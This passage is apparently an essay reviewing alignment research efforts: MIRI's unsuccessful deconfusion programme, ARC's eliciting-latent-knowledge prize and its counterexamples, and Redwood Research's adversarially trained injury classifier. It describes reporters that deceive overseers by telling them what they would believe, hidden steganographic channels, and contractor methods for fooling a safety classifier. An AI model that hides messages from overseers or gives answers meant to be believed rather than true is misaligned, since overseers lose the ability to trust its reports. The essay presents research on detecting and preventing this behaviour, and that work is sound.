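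Kwa attributed the poor results to the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of communicating with him. He did not think the group would have done better alone, because learning how Soares worked was the point of the bet.

Soares's method of deconfusion starts from two conflicting intuitions, which researchers examine with philosophy, mathematics and computer science until the conflict goes away. In one exercise, a driver passes a cliff without swerving off it. The driver feels that swerving was possible, but if the universe is deterministic, it was not. Kwa saw only an unclear use of the word "could" in the exercise, and he never learned how Soares found conflicts worth studying.

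Jeremy Gillen, a teammate, found Kwa's complaint about concrete problems odd, because turning vague confusion into concrete problems was a large part of what they were there to learn. His example was his own attempt to describe a simple agent that could improve its picture of the world without changing what its goal meant. His first version could replace a rough part of the picture with a more detailed one, but another teammate, Peter Barnett, noticed that it could not plan to gather evidence. Fixing this required the agent to model its own future planning, which led Gillen back to problems that MIRI had studied years before. The exercise taught him a lot, though it produced nothing new for other researchers. Kwa answered that people learning a skill should succeed at least half the time, and that the team had been succeeding less often than that.

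The other participants remembered the year differently. Gillen said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, and he thought the secrecy rules were basically reasonable. But he called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment, and estimated that communication problems had about halved its speed. Vivek Hebbar, whose collaboration with Soares had attracted Kwa to the project, was still working on an idea he credited to Soares's mentoring. Barnett's view was between Kwa's and Gillen's. He recalled that the team had begun by asking how other groups' alignment plans might fail, but that Soares later seemed to think the goal had always been to understand cognition. Barnett thought the team could have avoided losing several months to work that Soares did not consider promising.

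Soares commented after the others had finished and said he had only skimmed the text. As he remembered it, Hebbar had asked him to mentor the group, and he had offered money but was reluctant to give much of his time. They settled for occasional attention from him, which neither side thought ideal. He added that if he had seen a way to solve alignment through experiments on a small language model, he would have been doing them himself.

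Researchers planning to mentor a team can learn a good deal from this exchange, especially because they can compare Kwa's account with others in the replies. It offers much less technical instruction. Kwa left some things out because he was unsure how much Soares would want him to share.

Kwa also argued that alignment researchers should rely more on experiments than on early conceptual work. One of his examples was Einstein, who discovered relativity from very little data. Kwa thought this would have been easy with better measurements. Another reader defended conceptual work at length in a comment under Kwa's dialogue, and Kwa noted in the text that a reader's comment had changed his mind about Einstein. He wanted his next projects to have better feedback. His METR staff page, *Thomas Kwa*, lists interpretability research and then a job at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems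 can do.

### How MIRI has looked back since 2024

In January 2024 Bourgon, by then chief executive, quoted Soares's admission of failure in a MIRI update that recounted the organisation's history. He wrote that MIRI had continued to support the 2017 programme on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022 while it looked for better plans. He conceded that the field had made little technical progress, "including at MIRI", and announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. In a footnote, his colleague Lisa Thiergart objected that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. Bourgon did not say what the 2017 programme had found or which of Soares's three explanations now seemed right.

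MIRI's later statements mostly concern its change of course. In December 2024, MIRI (2024) wrote that progress had been far too slow to prevent disaster and that it would concentrate on informing policymakers and the public. A year later, MIRI (2025) disclosed that its annual spending had peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, and had fallen to $5.4 million in 2022 after it scaled back. These figures cover the whole organisation, so they give only an upper limit on what the failed programme cost in those years.

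The 2025 figures accompanied MIRI's first fundraiser in six years. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported that it raised $3.4 million towards a target of $6 million, and that MIRI received a further gift of $10 million. MIRI's larger supporters evidently did not need a full account of the old research, though by then they were funding a different kind of work.

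In the comments under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* on the EA Forum, one reader asked for a list of past projects and their costs. For any that were too dangerous to describe, the reader suggested giving the hours spent, the general type of project and whether it was still running. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, replied that MIRI published no exhaustive lists because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one in detail, not because of secrecy.

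When the reader asked about failures, Sabien named an ambitious "research push of 2020/2021" that had involved many people. He thought it had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. His dates do not match the 2017 programme, so he may have meant a different project or misremembered the years. He offered a few lessons, including that projects need an owner with a clear and ambitious vision, and that small, clear projects work out more often than large, vague ones. He apologised that this felt "sort of useless".

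## ARC's prize for eliciting latent knowledge

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) began offering cash prizes for ideas for getting an AI system to tell people what it knows. ARC was about a year old and had two researchers, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. Christiano had co-written the 2020 reports on debate and had since come to think that the most severe difficulties would remain even if debate and similar schemes worked as intended. ARC called the remaining problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Knowledge is "latent" when a model uses it internally but does not reveal it in its output.

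### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault to explain the problem. An AI system guards a diamond by operating a building full of devices, many of which its owner does not understand. The system relies on a predictor, a model that predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a planned sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video scores best.

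Some plans produce a good video without keeping the diamond safe. Under one such plan, a thief might take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows it still on its pedestal. The owner would approve this plan as readily as one that protected the diamond. Extra cameras might help for a while, but a capable enough system could find plans that get around them too.

However, to predict the fake picture correctly, the predictor must have computed that something would happen to the camera. If the owner could ask whether the diamond was still there and get an honest answer, she could reject the plan without understanding the trick. ARC therefore imagined adding a reporter, a part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the right answer, such as simple plans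 in which any tampering is obvious.

At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. Both are right whenever the person would be right, which covers every training example. When the camera shows a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

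The training data doesn't show developers which kind they have. If the people labeling the examples make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the other kind because it copies the mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a comic example of a chatbot that has learned to give whatever answer its questioner is most likely to believe. When asked for a superintelligent insight, it delights the questioner by replying that all problems are the fault of the questioner's outgroup.

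### Builder and breaker

ARC studied ELK as a game between two players. A builder proposes a way of training the reporter. A breaker then describes a possible world in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. The proposal fails unless the builder can argue that this world is implausible or that the training would work there. The breaker must show that the model understands the question, that the answer is plainly wrong and that the model has the information to know this.

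In most of these worlds, ARC assumed that the predictor and the people each reason with a different Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. ARC acknowledged that real models are messier, but it saw no reason why a good training method should fail if a predictor happened to work this way.

In one of ARC's own attempts at a solution, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the videos truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one that an observer doesn't think of. The observer sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer makes mistakes in training. The breaker responded with a reporter that imitates an ideal observer, who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter passes the training but still misses an attack that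 depends on physics no person knows.

The builder could next use AI assistants, perhaps trained through debate, to teach people the missing physics. ARC assumed for the sake of argument that the assistants would be honest, but objected that ordinary gradient descent might learn facts about the world with less computation than any process people can follow. A model that predicts how proteins fold, for example, may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. Because ARC wanted a solution that added little to the computation the predictor needed, it could not assume that people would ever understand everything the predictor had learned.

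Christiano and colleagues insisted on the worst case for two main reasons. A method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. They also thought they could test ideas faster on simple imaginary cases than through experiments. They were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving ELK or understand much better what made it difficult.

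### What ARC wanted from the contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. It promised $5,000 for any proposal that survived every counterexample it had published, and $50,000 for one that it had not considered before and that looked promising enough, or that took a new idea to break. Contestants could win without solving ELK, but they had to force the breaker, who looked for counterexamples, to assume something new about the world.

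ARC also listed nine features of a hard case, and a proposal had to handle all of them together or explain why some were impossible. For example, the people's picture of the world may be far simpler than the predictor's, and translating between the two may take an enormous amount of computation. Preferring simple or fast reporters therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the human simulator may be simpler and faster than the direct translator. Another feature is that once tampering has succeeded, there may be no further action that would reveal it.

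ARC said a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute. It encouraged contestants to ask "dumb" questions and offered brief feedback on outlines. Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, wrote in a public appeal for entries that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. He said ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. He also expected most entrants to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules.

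A contest with these purposes could succeed even if every proposal failed. The number of people who learned to think about the problem and the number ARC hired would be better measures of its success than the quality of the winning ideas.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 30 proposals from 25 people by 14 January and awarded $70,000, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC would also have given Karnofsky $15,000, but his seat on its board made him ineligible. He estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest. He did not think his proposals were a substantive advance on alignment, but he felt he now understood the ELK report well enough to nitpick it.

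By the deadline in mid-February, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded $274,000 in total, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody received the top prize of $50,000.

### The proposals and how they failed

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspected that better training examples alone would not solve eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and that developers would need a regulariser, a penalty during training that depends on how the reporter works inside. Most of the winning ideas were attempts to find one. Its *ELK prize results* (2022) sorted about 90% of the entries into families and gave a counterexample for each family. Proposals with a known counterexample got at most an honourable mention.

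A popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help another AI do some task, most often guessing the predictor's internal state. This seems to favour honesty because a direct translator passes on real information about the vault, while a human simulator adds nothing beyond what the video shows.

A reporter can pass on information without telling the truth. For instance, it could have four ways of writing "yes" and choose among them to send two bits of code to the other AI. Hiding a message inside ordinary text like this is called steganography. When people do not know the answer to a question, the reporter could also choose its reply to suit the code. ARC thought such hidden channels were nearly always available, so proposals that failed because of them earned only an honourable mention.

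Better versions of the idea allowed only a few possible answers to each question, or required all the answers to be consistent. ARC's counterexample to these was a reporter that chooses between complete, coherent stories. Events on the dark side of the moon don't affect the video, so the reporter can invent them and encode information in what it invents. Contestants could avoid such irrelevant questions. But when somebody may have tampered with the camera, the video also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether there was any tampering. ARC was not sure that a reporter could encode information this way efficiently. These proposals won prizes because the counterexample needed a new, pessimistic assumption.

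Sam Marks won $20,000, the largest award of the first round, for the only winning entry in a family of proposals that relied on continuity. A series of thefts illustrates the idea. The thief raises the false screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on, until at the tenth theft the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody watching can see it. The ninth and tenth thefts are nearly identical, so a direct translator gives nearly identical answers, whereas a human simulator reports a missing diamond nine times and then reports that it is safe. Developers might therefore penalise reporters whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little.

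Proposals that favor continuous answers need a way to measure how much the world has changed, and the natural choice is to compare the predictor's internal states. ARC imagined a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the internal state, but it can mean that the diamond is gone. With such a predictor, the direct translator's answers jump around, and a human simulator's may jump less. Forcing the predictor to represent the world more smoothly does not clearly help, because the world itself can change abruptly. For example, a small change in a ball's momentum can put it in a very different place a few seconds later. ARC had not seen or been able to find a definition of continuity that avoided these problems.

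The other families met a similar fate:

| Proposal | How it could fail | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's state | The reporter uses that state as a source of randomness and picks any story that fits the video | Honourable mention |
| Penalise reporters whose workings help to predict what people will believe | The reporter simulates a person in a scrambled form that other models cannot use | Honourable mention |
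| Penalise reporters that depend on many parts of the predictor | It may take fewer parts to work out what a person will believe than to work out the truth | Prize |
| Compress the predictor's state so that it can answer questions but not show what a person would believe | The compressor simulates a person and keeps only that person's conclusions | Prize |
| Alter the predictor's state until the reporter's answer changes, then check that its other answers still make sense | The reporter reads the alteration as a coded instruction and gives the answers a person would expect | Prize |
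| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A stronger predictor starts to represent the world in a new way, and a human simulator is easier to add than a new translator | Prize |

In another proposal, the predictor hands part of its work to another AI that reasons in human terms. This seems to reward an honest description of the situation, since a false one would get no useful work in return. ARC's counterexample was a false description of a room with a computer running whatever calculation the predictor needs. The other AI carries out that calculation to work out what happens next in the room, so the predictor gets useful work from a description that has almost no connection with the vault.

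Other entrants suggested training several reporters and keeping those that agree. ARC replied that if training tends to produce human simulators, the simulators will agree with one another too.

### ARC's verdict on its own contest

ARC said very little about the contest itself. It was happy that so many people engaged with ELK and surprised by the number and quality of the entries. Several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and the proposals were more similar to one another than it had expected. ARC admitted that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. It also said that it had no doubt made mistakes, that it did not plan to correct them because it lacked the time, and that not winning a prize did not consistently mean an idea was poor.

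Those remarks are candid, but they do not address the purposes ARC and Karnofsky had stated beforehand. ARC did not report whether the contest led to any hires, whether any entry changed its research plans, how much time the judging took, or whether it would run such a contest again. The results are useful as a catalogue of failed ideas, because anyone who thinks of a continuity penalty can look up what went wrong with it, but they are much less useful to somebody planning a prize.

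ARC revealed more about its overall view of ELK in reply to a reader's question in the comments than in the post. After about nine months of work, it felt it had mostly ruled out solving the problem with a simple trick but had not met a fundamental obstacle. It put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at perhaps one in three. It planned to continue until someone showed that its core intuitions were flawed or a long time passed without tangible progress.

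One contestant disputed his result in the comments, and the exchange shows how uncertain some of the verdicts were. He had proposed running the reporter backwards, so that his model would take a question and an answer and generate the internal state the predictor would have if the answer were true. To answer a question about a new state, developers would check which answer made that state most probable. He argued that it is simpler to go straight from "diamond" to the predictor's representation of a diamond than to work out every situation in which a person would say "diamond".

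ARC's representative first grouped the idea with the proposals that steganography defeats, then realised he had been reading a different entry by the same contestant. He agreed that this version seemed more promising and sketched another way it might fail, but conceded that the sketch was not yet formal. Contestants whose ideas ARC had misread probably never found out if they did not argue publicly.

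### The objection to the worst-case standard

The liveliest disagreement was about how much a counterexample proves. ARC had rejected proposals to recognise a human simulator from its internal workings, because those workings might be scrambled. Its extreme example was indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that would make a program impossible to understand without changing what it does.

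The same contestant looked up the resources this takes. In 2017, scrambling a function that only checks whether 32 inputs are all true took 23.5 minutes and 11.6 gigabytes. He doubted that a scrambled simulator could ever compete with a plain translator. ARC answered that the overhead is a fixed multiple, so it stops mattering if direct translation is hard enough, and the rules of the game allowed it to be arbitrarily hard. The contestant accepted that the counterexample was valid under those rules but still believed the method would work in practice.

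A developer choosing a method for an actual system needs to know how likely it is to fail and how badly, and the game was not designed to answer that. ARC had written that situations like its counterexamples might or might not come up in practice. Its verdicts show that a proposal comes without a guarantee, but the proposal could still be useful, and the verdicts give no way to rank the 197 entries by how much each would help.

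Another critic in the comments thought the standard was blocking progress. Many different reporters fit any set of training examples, so choosing between them requires knowing something about the predictor's structure, but a method that must work for every possible predictor cannot assume any structure. ARC replied that it would not relax the problem until it found a fundamental reason why the original version was impossible.

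Users raised similar doubts when they reassessed the ELK report in the LessWrong Review. One reviewer, who had entered the contest while learning about AI safety, found it more natural to ask how much each proposal would reduce the risk. The reviewer asked whether ARC ever thought in those terms, and what it would do if powerful AI were two years away and the worst case remained unsolved.

Karnofsky had offered the best defence of ARC's approach in his appeal. He argued that alignment theorists have few ways to tell whether an insight is any good and can spend years on "fake progress", whereas under ARC's rules a researcher can find out within a day that an idea has failed. The contest supports him, since two researchers and their helpers got through nearly two hundred proposals within weeks. They could work that fast because ARC was asking a narrower question than the one most of its critics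 cared about.

The Berkeley reviewer valued the contest mainly for its effect on people. It taught the reviewer how ARC thinks and why alignment is difficult. For two months ELK was one of the main topics of conversation among local researchers, and there were weekend retreats about it. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people, and quite plausibly more than 500, had engaged with ELK. A friend the reviewer had invited to Berkeley to work on ELK stayed and later joined the AI company Anthropic. The reviewer suspected that the contest had sped this up considerably but did not know how many similar cases there were.

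This is the best available evidence on the contest's educational purpose, but it comes from one enthusiastic participant who guessed at the numbers. The reviewer also complained that the report was long and dense and did not explain how ELK fitted into a larger plan for alignment, which left people unsure whether solving it would solve everything or only one part. So much attention on a single problem may also have reduced independent thinking. A second reviewer called the ELK report one of the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the field and praised it for getting so many people to work on the same problem at once.

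### An earlier prize that faded

Christiano had also funded the AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019 and rewarded the best recent writing on alignment in general. After the first round, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano called it a success in *From Announcement*. They had received over 40 entries, far more than they had hoped for, and tripled the planned prize money of $5,000.

LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* records how interest declined:

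| Round | Entries | Awards | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

These amounts add up to $60,000, although the same page gives a total of $50,000. Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the prize in *Announcement*, writing that participation had slowed from round to round and that the prize was not worth continuing in its current form. One of them explained further in the comments that novelty had attracted many people at first, but the prize carried little money or prestige. He thought that offering ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries, and he found it no fun to work on a project that was not growing.

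Participants had other explanations. One winner, who had felt discouraged during the second round, suspected that beginners gave up when they saw how polished the winning entries were. Another commenter said the prize money seemed to go to people who would have done the work anyway. A third said that, as far as he could see, none of the winners had a full-time job outside alignment. The winner who had felt discouraged replied that he had developed his third-round ideas in his spare time, while doing research on molecule design and finishing his coursework.

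The organiser was persuaded that beginners need gradual rewards, not one-off competitions for large sums, and suggested paying people to study or to mentor others. Mowshowitz promised to write up his lessons within a month and asked readers to pester him if he did not. They reminded him several times, but a later commenter could not find the write-up among his posts.

ARC's contest avoided some of these problems. Contestants had one defined question to work on, and anyone who met the standard won at least $5,000, however good the other entries were. One of the ELK report's co-authors estimated that someone starting with the finished report would need about 20 hours to produce a serious proposal and would have roughly even odds of winning that amount. The main prizes averaged about $7,800, compared with $3,500 in the earlier contest.

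It is unclear how much these differences contributed to the 197 entries, because other things had changed by 2022, including new programmes that were bringing people into the field. ARC also ran its ELK contest only once, and the AI Alignment Prize had looked like a success after one round too.

### ARC's research after the contest

ARC stayed with ELK but moved to a more mathematical approach. Its next blog post after the prize results announced a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, which ARC called an open problem "currently central to our approach" to ELK. The presumption is an ordinary rule of thumb. For example, if a program outputs 1 only when two intermediate results are both 1, and each is 1 a tenth of the time, a sensible first guess is that the output is 1 a hundredth of the time. Someone who then discovers that the two results are linked should revise the guess.

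ARC wanted a general procedure, which it called a heuristic estimator, for making and revising such guesses. Roughly, an explanation of why the predictor usually expects to see a diamond should stop fitting when the picture comes from a fake, and developers could treat the mismatch as an alarm. ARC's short announcement linked the new work to ELK but did not mention the contest, so it is unclear whether the entries influenced the change of approach.

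In 2023, ARC offered a smaller prize for fast solutions to two problems about matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a table of numbers. Its *Matrix completion prize results* reported several useful submissions but no complete solution, and ARC gave three partial prizes of $500 each.

The problems tested a property that ARC wanted its estimator to have. Suppose there are three arrows, each of length 1. The overlap between two arrows (their dot product) is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An estimator is given that the second arrow has an overlap of 0.9 with each of the others, but is given nothing about the overlap between the first and third. The natural first guess for the missing overlap is 0. With this guess, adding the first and third arrows and subtracting the second gives an arrow whose squared length is 3 − 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.9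 + 0, or −0.6. A squared length can't be negative, so the guess must be wrong. The first and third arrows both point nearly the same way as the second, so they can't be at right angles to each other.

ARC had hoped for an estimator that would avoid this kind of mistake for every combination of arrows, even in very large tables. ARC's main conclusion from the prize was that the problems are hard and that it was probably not overlooking a simple solution. The post's author guessed that a weaker version was possible, in which the work grows much faster as the required precision rises, but thought even that would be challenging.

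ARC therefore no longer expected its estimator to rule out every impossible guess in advance. A separate proof by Eric Neyman gave another reason for this. It showed that no fast estimator could have a related property along with the others ARC wanted, unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same. ARC settled for a weaker requirement, under which the estimator may start with an impossible guess as long as it corrects the guess when shown a proof about the particular combination in question. In the example, it could begin with an overlap of 0 and would have to raise it once someone pointed out the −0.6.

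## Redwood Research's injury classifier

In August 2021, Redwood Research began trying to build a system that could continue a story without ever describing an injury. Paul Christiano had proposed the project. His organisation, ARC, studied the worst-case behaviour of hypothetical models on paper, while Redwood wanted to find such behaviour in a real model and train it away.

The injuries stood in for catastrophes, such as a future AI system seizing control of the computers it runs on. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, explained the reasoning to Filan (2022) in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. He divided alignment into two difficulties. The first is that people may be unable to tell whether a model's action was good, which debate and ELK address. The second is that even if they can tell, checking every action may cost too much once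 the model is in wide use, and a single unchecked failure could do irreversible harm. To study rare failures separately from the first difficulty, Redwood chose a kind of failure that a careful reader could recognise.

Ziegler described two ways a model that only seemed well behaved might fail. It might behave well until it met a situation that clearly differed from its training, or it might misbehave at random, so rarely that its developers would probably never see it. Redwood roughly measured the first risk by timing how long people took to write a passage that fooled the classifier, and the second by counting how often injuries got past it in ordinary stories.

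Redwood used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs on which a model fails and then training the model on them. Most earlier work of this kind used image classifiers and pictures with changes too small for a person to notice. Redwood let its attackers write any text they liked.

### The plan of September 2021

Redwood announced the project on the forums while it was still under way. Redwood planned to train a classifier to recognise injuries and use it to filter the output of a story-writing model. It would then use the classifier's scores as rewards to train a single model that wrote safe stories without a filter. The filter had to leave the stories about as good as before, so that readers comparing filtered and unfiltered sentences would prefer the filtered one about half the time.

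Redwood wanted a classifier so good that nobody could find a story opening with a noticeable chance of leading to an injury. It was less sure what failure rate to aim for. Engineers count reliability in nines, so 99.9% is three nines. Redwood guessed that it wanted "enough nines that we had to do something novel and interesting". The researchers who tested debate had set a target of 90% beforehand. Because Redwood had no such target, it later had more trouble saying what its results meant.

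In the announcement, Redwood also said it would not count a missed injury as a failure if the story-writing model did not understand that anyone had been hurt. In one snippet, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the next sentence reports that a few "were successful". Smaller language models continued this story as though Fil were fine, so Redwood did not count the mistake. Redwood was concerned about AI systems that knowingly do harm, rather than ones that miss an implication. The team's later paper counted every injury that the classifier let through, whether or not the model had understood it.

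Redwood also dropped the second step, which was to train a model that needed no filter. It reasoned that such a model would add little, because developers could build the classifier into the story-writing model and run it with almost no extra computation. It later said that it no longer completely stood by this argument.

### The generator, the classifier and the contractors

The generator was GPT-Neo, a language model that Redwood trained further on fan fiction. Given three sentences of a story, it wrote a fourth. The classifier, a smaller model, took all four sentences as input and gave a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the last one was to introduce an injury. If the score was above a fixed threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the generator wrote another, up to 100 times.

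Contractors labeled the classifier's training data. Under their instructions, a sentence counted as injurious if it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. The harm had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted as injuries, but damage to robots and skeletons did not. The contractors had to ask how to label injuries to vampires and the Terminator.

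Injuries are rare in ordinary fan fiction, so the researchers used simple rules to search for likely ones. For example, the word "sliced" suggested an injury if the text nearby mentioned a sword and not bread. This gave them an initial set of 166,210 labelled snippets, about a tenth of them injurious.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describe three rounds of attacks on the classifier that came out of this:

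| Round | How the attack worked | Snippets added to training | Share that labellers called injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Contractors wrote injurious snippets and watched the score until it fell below 5% | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrase | The language model GPT-3 reworded successful manual attacks, and Redwood kept versions that the classifier accepted | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted | Contractors rewrote injurious snippets with the help of software | 4,904 | 62% |

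The contractors were supposed to submit only snippets they believed were injurious, but in the manual round labellers agreed with them less than half the time, so many of the attacks were evidently borderline.

The rewriting tool highlighted the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. The contractor could change one word after another this way, checking each time that someone in the story still got hurt.

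Redwood needed people for this because no program could reliably tell whether a reworded passage still described an injury. If one could, Redwood would have used it as the classifier. Redwood made the point more generally in its announcement. Anyone with a trick for finding the classifier's mistakes, such as checking with a second model, could use the same trick to improve the classifier, which leaves only the mistakes that no available trick will find.

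Redwood's accounts differ on whether it tried to automate the attacks. Its first post on the results said the team had not bothered to train a language model to write them, because such a model would have roughly the same information as the classifier. But the paper describes an attempt in which the researchers trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded a language model for writing snippets on which the classifiers disagreed. The snippets were too similar, and often the classifiers disagreed only because one had flagged a harmless sentence. Filan questioned the argument against training such a model, pointing out that people would label whatever it wrote, which would add new information. Ziegler conceded that the team had probably overstated its case.

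### What the strict threshold achieved

During the attacks, a snippet got past the classifier if it was given less than a 5% chance of injury. For the finished system, Redwood chose thresholds of about 0.2%, the strictest that did not noticeably reduce the quality of the stories. Contractors who compared filtered with unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones a little over 49% of the time, where 50% would have meant no loss of quality.

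In ordinary stories, the unfiltered generator introduced an injury in about 2.4% of its sentences. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that the baseline classifier, before any adversarial training, reduced this to 0.003%, roughly 800 times lower. To reach that rate, the classifier rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences in the test data.

To estimate that rate, the researchers had to correct for how often the classifier rejects sentences. Suppose a fight scene is so violent that the classifier accepts only one continuation in 20. In a random sample of the generator's sentences, accepted continuations of this scene appear only a twentieth as often as the scene. But the finished system keeps generating continuations until the classifier accepts one, so it always outputs an accepted sentence, and the classifier has had about 20 chances to make a mistake. The researchers therefore gave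 each accepted sentence from this scene 20 times the weight of one from a scene where the classifier accepts everything.

They tested four classifiers on 100,033 ordinary snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. Each classifier had the same amount of training data, with adversarial examples replacing some of the ordinary ones:

| Training data | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Estimated failures per 100,000 filtered sentences | Harmless snippets rejected |
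|---|---|---|---|
| Initial snippets only | 2 | 3.0 | 25.5% |
| With manual attacks | 3 | 4.9 | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases as well | 2 | 3.4 | 27.8% |
| With tool-assisted rewrites as well | 2 | 2.2 | 24.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement is in the first row, so it came from the basic classifier and the strict threshold. The apparent improvement from 3.0 to 2.2 means little, because the plausible range was 0 to 7.0 for the baseline and 0 to 5.6 for the final classifier. One more missed sentence was enough to raise the estimate to 4.9.

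The test could hardly have shown an improvement. Even a perfect classifier would have missed 0 injuries instead of 2, and a classifier that misses 2 on average will miss none about 13% of the time by chance. Looser thresholds give better evidence because every classifier lets more injuries through, which makes differences easier to see. The adversarially trained classifiers did not do noticeably better or worse at those thresholds either.

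Filan observed that a story can continue sensibly in many ways, whereas a player who wants to win at Go must choose from a much narrower range of moves. Ziegler agreed, and guessed that a threshold this strict would make a system considerably worse at a task like Go.

The test stories were also narrower than Redwood had intended. The team had trained the generator on only the first part of an archive sorted by file name, which was mostly stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. When a character asked the narrator's name, the generated answer was "Alex" about 70% of the time. Redwood knew this by September 2021 but had not yet fixed it, and later decided not to because it had collected all its data with that generator. Ziegler acknowledged that the ordinary stories might therefore have tested the classifier on a limited range of injuries, and that a weaker generator might have made it easier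 to maintain quality.

### What adversarial training achieved

The benefits of adversarial training showed up only against deliberate attacks. Redwood measured how long its contractors needed, on average, to find a snippet that was injurious but scored below the strict threshold:

| Method of attack | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
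| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Training roughly doubled the time in both cases. The figures of 13 and 26 minutes appeared in Redwood's first post and did not change. Redwood later ran the comparison without the tool and added it to the paper that autumn. The version that Ziegler, Nix and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has the same four figures as the last revision, from November 2022.

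Two other results favoured adversarial training. The final classifier caught most of the contractors' attacks on earlier versions, while attacks that fooled the final classifier worked almost as well on those versions. This suggests that training had fixed some weaknesses without introducing many new ones. The remaining failures also seemed milder. A researcher who did not know which classifier each snippet had fooled rated ten snippets per classifier from 1 to 10 for how blatant the injury was. In the worst example against the baseline, a character explicitly lost a hand, while in the worst against the final classifier, a scene in the afterlife only implied that a character's father had died.

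Ten snippets and one rater are weak evidence. Ziegler and colleagues also reported that when they used the tool to attack the classifiers, they could construct more blatant failures than the contractors did, partly because they used different tactics. The doubling therefore describes what a particular group of contractors could do.

### The first post and the question it left out

Redwood published its results in a forum post in May 2022. It described the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the likelihood of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal. It reported that adversarial training had improved robustness without harming performance on ordinary stories, and it discussed at length the conceptual questions that the project had helped the team think through.

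It also said that the rewriting tool made finding a failure about a thousand times cheaper. At a failure rate of 0.003%, a researcher sampling at random would have to label about 30,000 snippets to find one mistake, at a cost of about $10,000. A contractor with the tool found one in 13 minutes, for about $8. A reader objected that a contractor without the tool would look for mistakes on purpose rather than sample at random. Redwood agreed and compared contractors with and without the tool. Unaided contractors needed 20 minutes (see the table above), so the tool made them about one and a half times as fast.

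Oliver Habryka of the Alignment Forum asked in the comments whether the project had worked. He had hoped for a method that would make a system many orders of magnitude harder to fool, until an unaided person could not do it at all. He wrote that doubling the time needed to fool the system was still a gain, and that several doublings might amount to a guarantee, but that the first was probably the easiest. He noted that neither the post nor the paper discussed this much.

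A member of the team called this an excellent question, wished the post had answered it, and admitted hoping for more. The team member still defended the classifier as quite robust by machine learning standards, guessing that an unaided person would need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure. They attributed the limited progress mainly to having only 4,900 examples, which is not many for a model of that size. They also estimated that the tool made attacks around ten times faster, but this turned out to be far too high for the contractors.

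By August, Ziegler was calling the results "a little bit disappointing". The team had originally hoped adversarial training would provide many nines of reliability, but he told Filan that it had provided none on ordinary stories.

### The September postmortem

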